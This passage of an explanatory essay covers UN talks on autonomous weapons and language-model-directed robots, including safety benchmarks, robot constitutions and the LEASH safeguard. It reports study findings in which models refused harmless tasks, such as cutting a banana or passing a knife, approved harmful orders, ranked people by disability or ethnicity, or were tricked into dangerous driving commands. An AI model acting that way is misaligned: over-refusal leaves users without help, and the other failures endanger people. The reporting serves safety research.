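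The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. Experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The conference president, Julien Thöni, expects the talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Three days later the ICRC's president, Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

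As of December 2026, the existing law of war, including proportionality, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. No global treaty requires a human to make the proportionality judgement or bans autonomous weapons that target people. Even a binding version of the experts' text might change little if each state could decide how much human judgement a situation calls for.

Løvold concludes that states that want strict rules will have to seek them outside the convention. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, negotiating treaties that no single country could veto. But Russia, the United States and China never joined either treaty, and several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise set clear limits for the countries that sign it without binding the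 armies most likely to use the weapons.

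## Robots directed by language models

A household robot has to work among children, pets, knives and medicines in homes its makers have never seen, whereas a commander can confine a drone to empty farmland for 30 minutes. Nobody could write rules in advance for everything that might happen in those homes. Some developers therefore let a large language model, which is software trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text, choose what the robot does. A vision-language model works similarly but also takes in images.

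### From an instruction to a movement

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, divides the work between two models. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, gives the example of asking a humanoid robot to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot handles the request in four steps:

1. The planner, a vision-language model called Gemini Robotics ER 2, receives the instruction and the video from the robot's cameras.
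2. It breaks the task into smaller steps, such as walking to the table and picking up the can.
3. It passes each step to a second model, which turns images and words into motor commands.
4. It checks the video to see whether the step worked, then moves on or tries again.

Other systems choose from a fixed list of actions. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, SayCan. A language model estimates the probability that each action on the list suits the instruction. The software multiplies each estimate by the probability that the robot can complete that action, and the robot takes the action with the highest result.

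Suppose someone spills hot tea on their hand and asks for help. The language model gives "fetch cold water" a probability of 0.6 and "fetch a cloth" 0.5. The robot succeeds at carrying water 60% of the time and at carrying a cloth 90% of the time. Multiplying the two numbers for each action gives 0.36 for the water and 0.45 for the cloth, so the robot fetches the cloth and the burn goes untreated.

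An investigator could find Uber's one-second delay in its software, and the Munich planner's weights are in its formula. SayCan's code contains only a multiplication, with no number for how bad a burn is. Any trade-off between the burn and the mess lies somewhere else:

- in the training data, which shaped the model's estimate that water suits the request slightly better
- in written rules that developers add to the model's prompt, the text it receives with each request
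- in the limits of the lower-level controller, such as how fast the arm may move with a full cup

### Rules that a model writes

Of these three, the written rules are the easiest for people to inspect and change. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call such a list of rules a "robot constitution". They used Google's models to write most of theirs:

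1. They took ordinary pictures of homes and offices, recorded by robots and by people wearing cameras.
2. A vision-language model proposed a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change.
3. The model invented several contexts for the new picture, each with desirable and undesirable instructions. Picking up a chainsaw suits a demolition robot but not a robot butler.
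4. It wrote rules to prevent the undesirable actions, for example "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
5. In the best-performing method, software went through the rules and kept one only if it added something new and caused no ethical conflict with the others.

The researchers then had a language model amend the rules by repeatedly finding a situation in which a rule would give a bad result and rewriting the rule to cover it. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human, so a robot that followed it literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended law tells the robot to minimise harm instead. This allows the surgery, but it replaces a hard constraint with something closer to a weighted sum of harms. The robot must now compare the harm of the operation with the harm of the disease, and the law does not specify how to weight them.

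### What the ASIMOV benchmark measures

Sermanet and colleagues also published the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable. Some come with pictures, and others are based on injury reports from American hospitals or on ethical dilemmas. One question describes a school custodian who has just mopped the hallway and is about to leave without putting up warning signs. The score is the percentage of answers that match those of human raters.

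The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in two modes. In adversary mode, they prompted the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution if it had one.

| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's three laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Two rules based on the idea of a good person, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
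| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline score of 84.3% is the average of the two modes for the 128 rules, compared with 58.6% without a constitution. Most of that gain comes from adversary mode. In normal mode the 128 rules add only about four percentage points, and even that may overstate their effect. The researchers compared 339 constitutions, so the best one is probably ahead partly by chance. They also asked the model a different question when it had no constitution, which they acknowledge put it at a disadvantage.

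The better case for a constitution is that it protects people when someone has tampered with the model. But a separate check on the model's commands may be just as important as the constitution. In seven driving scenes, attackers had tricked a model into giving a dangerous command, such as hitting a pedestrian. A second model that checked the commands caught all seven with some constitutions, but it also did so without one when its prompt was careful enough.

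The 128 rules run to about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues value written rules partly because people can review and edit them, but that is hard with a text this long. Amending rules does not always help either, since it lowered the score of Asimov's laws in both modes.

In a live test, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. This false intervention was harmless. The model also objected to cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. The researchers do not treat that as a plain error, because people disagree about using animals for food. They do not recommend a single constitution for all robots and want people to adapt the rules to local laws and values.

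### Seeing danger in time

A robot has to notice danger through its cameras, often within seconds. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* with ASIMOV-2.0, a new version of the benchmark. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the most likely type of injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. With video, accuracy fell by 40% for GPT-5, 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and less for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

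The researchers also asked for the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury in each video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by about 0.75 seconds on average. That may be accurate enough for warning someone about a wet floor, but probably not for catching a cup, which falls from a table to the floor in less than half a second.

In another test, the models received limits such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and had to point to suitable objects in a picture. They broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They did better with more computing time for reasoning, and small, fast models generally did worse than large ones. A designer may therefore have to choose between judging danger well and judging it soon enough.

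Newer models have since replaced all of these. With Gemini Robotics 2, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a further version of its ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the new planner follows safety instructions and detects people better than its predecessor and other leading models, though Google ran these tests on its own product. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because testing a model does not establish what a particular robot may safely do at a particular site.

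### Current models in control of a robot arm

In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let current models control robot arms. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks, which each model attempted three times, and 13 tasks on a real arm, which each model attempted once. They counted a run as harmful if it caused harm or could easily have done so, for example if the arm carried a knife over someone's hand.

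The safeguard, also called LEASH, uses a second model to score the safety of the instruction, each proposed action and certain irreversible steps on a scale from 0 to 1. The software blocks anything that does not score above a set threshold. The table shows the share of harmful runs.

| Model | Simulation | Simulation with LEASH | Real arm | Real arm with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
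| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Without LEASH, GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk directly over a power strip. Gemini 4 Argon kept moving a knife above a basket when a hand entered it. GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 caused some of their harm through clumsy movement rather than bad judgement. The results on the real arm are encouraging but rest on few runs. Even with no harm in 13 runs, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 21%.

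LEASH achieved this without making the robots refuse everything, since every model also completed more tasks safely with it than without it. It added less than 2% to task time for the two models the researchers timed.

Tasks with blades near people were an exception. On the real arm, the four better models never succeeded in moving a cleaver around a person's hand or handing someone a small knife. Many attempts ended before the robot had properly begun, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks in simulation. A robot that won't pass anyone a knife is safe in one sense, but someone with weak hands who bought it to help with cooking may be left unable to prepare a meal.

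### Orders a robot should refuse

Azeem and colleagues examined two other dangers, discrimination and obedience to harmful orders. To test for discrimination, they wrote 16 prompts about robot tasks and inserted descriptions of people, such as "a child" or "a blind person". In one prompt, a rescue robot had to give each person a low, medium or high priority. In another, a factory robot had to decide how much to trust a co-worker. The models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people.

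The researchers also gave the models requests in free-form language. The models accepted some dangerous, violent or unlawful ones, including requests to take away a person's mobility aid. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University after the study appeared in a journal, reports that every model approved at least one command that could have caused serious harm. None of the models was therefore safe with unrestricted requests, but the result does not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter the problem.

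Promptfoo's *LLM Robot Bias & Violence* (2024), an entry in a software company's database, lists the models as versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Their developers have since released much more capable models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. RoboRisk partly repeats the finding about harmful orders. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both dropped a phone into water when told to, although ruining a phone is much less serious than taking someone's wheelchair. PokeBot's RoboAPI, a commercial service for controlling robots, rarely refused a harmful instruction.

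RoboRisk has no category for discrimination, so its results cannot show whether newer models still rank people by disability or ethnicity. Leaving personal details out of the prompt might not prevent such ranking, because a robot with a camera can detect that someone uses a wheelchair. German and EU rules forbid driverless cars from valuing lives differently based on such characteristics, but a rescue robot's developers would have to write that rule themselves and test whether the model follows it.

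### Moral Machine questions for language models

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Kazuhiro Takemoto, 2023) tested how four language models weigh lives in the Moral Machine's crash scenarios. Like most people, the models generally chose to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their choices were often more extreme. Where people chose to save one group fairly often, a model might choose it almost every time. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 also differed from people in other ways.

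A follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), compared 52 models. Among openly released models, larger ones tended to match people's choices more closely. Newer versions of a model did not consistently match them better than older ones, so a software update could unintentionally change whom a machine favours.

*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, from 2024, put the scenarios to five models in ten languages and found that the same model's preferences changed with the language. Wording can matter too. In 2023 Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in several ways whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against.

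All these models are old. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that text-only tests only partly predict what robots do. A planner that refuses to hit a pedestrian in a written dilemma may still have a robot carry a knife over someone's hand. The inconsistency is more worrying than the mismatch with public opinion, because matching the public would sometimes be wrong. A car that favoured the young, as the public prefers, would break German law. But if a robot's choice changes when its owner switches from English to Turkish, neither the owner nor a regulator can know which trade-off they have accepted.

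### A care robot whose owner refuses help

Suppose an 82-year-old woman has fallen in her kitchen and tells her care robot that she is fine, and that it must not lift her or call anyone. One of Sermanet and colleagues' sample constitutions instructs the robot to always put people's safety and well-being first, but also to obtain consent before doing anything, and here the two instructions conflict. The table compares four designs.

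| Design | She is bruised but thinking clearly | She has hit her head and is becoming confused |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule: call for help after every fall | An ambulance comes against her will | She gets help |
| Ranked list: safety, then consent | An ambulance comes against her will | She gets help |
| Ranked list: consent, then safety | The robot respects her refusal | She stays on the floor |
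| Free judgement by the model | The robot probably respects her refusal and checks on her later | The robot probably calls, but it may miss the confusion |

If safety is ranked first, the list works just like the strict rule. A fall at 82 always carries some risk, so the robot never considers her consent. The designers could set it to ignore risks below, say, 2%, but that would mean choosing an intervention threshold.

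The value of free judgement, which looks best in the table, depends on how often the model is right. If the woman refuses help in 100 such falls and has a serious injury in five of them, the strict rule leads to 95 needless calls and misses no injuries, while ranking consent first leads to no calls and misses all five. A model using its own judgement might make ten needless calls and miss one injury. It would then do better than the strict rule if missing an injury is less than 85 times as bad as a needless call, and better than putting consent first if it is more than 2.5 times as bad. Many people would probably choose a ratio between those two. However, the model's accuracy in this example is invented, and the drop in scores from text to video suggests that a real robot might do much worse.

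Even a robot that always judged danger correctly would face hard cases. A woman may suspect that she has broken her hip, understand the danger, and still refuse help because she is afraid of dying in hospital. Doctors in many countries must respect such a refusal from an adult who is able to decide. A robot that calls for help anyway overrides her right to decide, though this isn't a false intervention, because the robot is right about the danger.

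She could settle part of this in advance. For example, she might tell the robot to accept her refusal of help if she can answer three simple questions, and to call her daughter if she is still on the floor after 20 minutes. She would then have made the trade-off herself, and the model would only have to judge whether she answered sensibly. Her instructions might not fit every fall, and she might change her mind, but following them would be more predictable than leaving the decision to the model and would respect her wishes better than following a manufacturer's rule.

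For now, developers may not build this robot on Google's planner. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the planner's uses and limits, tells users not to use the planner for safety-critical work, including healthcare.

### Fixed limits around a learned planner

Developers usually put a learned planner inside limits that it cannot change. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of safeguards, from a model that reasons about what an action would mean for people at the top to simpler systems that prevent collisions at the bottom. International standards for industrial robots cover hazards such as collisions, including how to limit the power and force of robots that work alongside people.

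The controller enforces these limits whatever the planner outputs. Suppose an arm needs half a second to detect a person and stop. If the arm moves at 1 metre per second and someone walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the gap closes by up to 1.3 metres in that time, so the person must be at least that far away when detection begins. If the arm moves at 0.2 metres per second, 0.9 metres is enough. A slower arm can work closer to people, but its tasks take longer.

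A learned model that stops a robot near people does not provide the same guarantee as a safety-rated system. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halted a humanoid robot when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its models' ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". If the model fails to recognise someone lying on the floor, a separate sensor still has to stop the robot.

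A robot can stay within limits on speed, force and distance while handing someone the wrong pills or serving peanuts to a person with an allergy. LEASH partly addresses this problem, because its second model evaluates each action in the context of the scene. However, the planner and the second model follow the same written policy. If the policy does not specify whether safety or consent comes first, the second model has no better basis for deciding than the planner.

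Fixed limits restrict help as well as harm. Sermanet and colleagues note that a factory may want its robots to freeze when people are near, while a hospital may need them to work close to people. A care robot that had to stay a metre away from people could not help anyone up. Lifting a 60-kilogram woman takes about 590 newtons, so a robot whose arms were limited to 150 newtons could not lift her off the floor even if she asked for help. A manufacturer could raise the limit for a robot that lifts people, but the arms could then injure her more badly if the planner chose the wrong place to hold her or lifted her after she had refused.
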